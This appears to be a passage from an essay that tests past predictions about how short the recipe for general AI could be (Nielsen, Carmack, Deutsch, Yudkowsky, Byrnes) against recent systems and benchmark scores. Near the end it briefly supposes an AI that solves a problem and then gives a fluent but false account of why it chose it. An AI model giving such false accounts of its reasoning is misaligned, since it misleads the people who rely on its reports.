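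Nielsen's prediction therefore still stands, but his reason for it looks weaker. He expected AI to need many simple and powerful ideas, but most of what microgpt lacks is speed, text and further stages of training. He put the brain's share of the human–chimpanzee difference at 125 million letters of English, which is about 370 times the length of nanochat.

Carmack's estimate of tens of thousands of lines has held up well so far. One programmer wrote most of nanochat, which is shorter than Carmack's estimate. The software that companies use to train models on many thousands of processors is surely much longer, though, and they keep most of it private. According to Clark, Carmack also put a 60 per cent chance on AGI by 2030, which is still several years away.

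Deutsch's single idea is harder to judge. He meant an idea about how minds create explanations. The transformer accounts for so much of the progress that it would be a fair candidate if he had meant an idea that would let machines write and reason about almost anything. He also thought researchers would get nowhere while they treated a mind as a device for turning experiences and rewards into ideas. Language models learn from recorded experience, and companies then train them further with rewards. Whether or not these models are general, they have gone much further than his 2012 essay gave anyone reason to expect.

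Yudkowsky's guess of a thousand deep insights now looks far too high. He has since said he was unpleasantly surprised by how little architectural complexity it took to build systems that generalise.

Researchers have also tried a long recipe. Since the 1980s, the Cyc project has been writing out common knowledge by hand as logical statements, and it claims 25 million of them. In 2008, Hanson thought this approach was promising, while Yudkowsky thought it had almost no chance of working. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* sides firmly with Yudkowsky on this point, since language models have far surpassed Cyc without importing any of its knowledge. The models also needed that kind of knowledge, but they got it from text, so nobody had to write it out as rules.

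According to the same review, an improvement to the transformer tends to help with speech, text and images alike. This counts against Minsky's view that intelligence relies on a vast diversity of processes. It favours Nielsen's guess that common principles lie behind abilities that look very different, though it doesn't show that the brain uses the same principles.

### What the systems can do now

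ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a player can work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. People can solve all of them. The best AI score was about half a per cent when the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that OpenAI's newest flagship model scored 62.7 per cent in September.

That score is for the foundation's Standard harness, the software that connects all companies' models to the test in the same way. With a different harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent. The model's parameters were the same, so more than a third of the possible score depended on ordinary code around the network. Measuring the recipe by the training program alone leaves that code out.

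*The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra also scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. When that tier appeared in July 2025, the best score was about 5 per cent, on an earlier version of the problems.

Open-ended research seems harder. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The study covered only two cases, and the model was older than GPT-6 Astra. Still, the task is closer to what Deutsch means by intelligence than a mathematics exam is, because the agents had to judge for themselves what would count as a good answer.

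### Is anything missing?

Some people conclude that short code and enough computation are sufficient for general intelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo made an early version of this argument in a comment under Yudkowsky's post, writing that GPT-3 was a simple, off-the-shelf transformer that became much better than GPT-2 just by being bigger. If this view is right, AI systems should keep gaining new abilities while their code stays about as complicated as it is now, a test that one of Hanson's readers proposed in 2017. The step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 passed this test. Later systems are harder to judge because companies have added reward-based training, tools and harnesses, and outsiders can't see how much code those additions took.

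Others think AI systems' knowledge came from people, so the recipe was never short. Ngo's doubts about the comparison with apes fit this view. In a discussion with Yudkowsky, Ngo argued, like Pope, that humans rose suddenly partly because of a sharp change in culture that has no counterpart in AI training. A language model has thousands of years of culture to learn from on its first day of training. If its abilities come mostly from text, progress should be slower wherever people have written little down, and the slow progress on household robots fits that prediction. AlphaGo Zero counts against any claim that machines can only recombine what people already know, but it had perfect feedback, which most fields don't offer.

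Byrnes and Deutsch think current systems still lack the essential algorithm. Byrnes said in 2025 that researchers have yet to discover a fairly simple learning method like the one in the human brain, and that they will probably do so within 25 years, though he isn't overwhelmingly confident. He doesn't expect anyone to understand the whole brain first, because AGI can do without some parts of it, such as the part that specifies which muscles to contract to vomit.

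Byrnes's main complaint about language models is that they don't keep learning as people do, whose synapses change throughout life. A model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so it retains what it learns during a task only while that information remains in its context window or notes. Byrnes doubts that any modification of today's training methods will fix this. He also thinks that once the new method does anything impressive, it will take very little further research, perhaps 30 person-years at most, to build a machine that outperforms people at nearly everything.

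If he is right, today's systems should stall on work that takes a person months to learn, and the new method should need far less data than they do. The ARC-AGI-3 scores are mild evidence against his view, because they show that carefully managing what is in a model's context can replace much of the need to change its parameters. But a person can work out one of these games in one sitting, and learning a profession takes far more than that.

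Deutsch makes a different complaint in The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*. He says that human thinking is mainly about choosing motivations rather than turning a prompt into an output. He therefore thinks that nobody can test for AGI as they would test a piece of software, which makes his view hard to refute with high benchmark scores. But he accepted a test proposed by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Deutsch would be convinced if a future GPT-8 solved quantum gravity and could explain why it had chosen that problem and how it had reached the answer.

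Altman's test combines solving a problem with having chosen it, and a machine could do the first without the second. It might solve quantum gravity because a physicist asked it to, and also give a fluent but false account of why it cared. Solving quantum gravity would be an enormous achievement even if Deutsch refused to call it general intelligence, and most people who worry or hope about AGI would probably stop caring about the definition. But on Deutsch's view, scaling up current systems should never produce a machine that finds its own problems, because they lack the idea that would make this possible.

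The evidence so far fits a combination of short code and a huge amount of human text better than it fits either alone. It is also compatible with the view that general intelligence needs an algorithm nobody has found yet, but machines have already done many things that were supposed to need such an algorithm. An easier test than solving quantum gravity would be to train a model only on text written before 1905 and see whether it could come up with special relativity. If it did, it would be very hard to defend Deutsch's position or the claim that language models merely return what people put into them. A failure would prove less, because there may not be enough surviving text from before 1905 to train a strong model.
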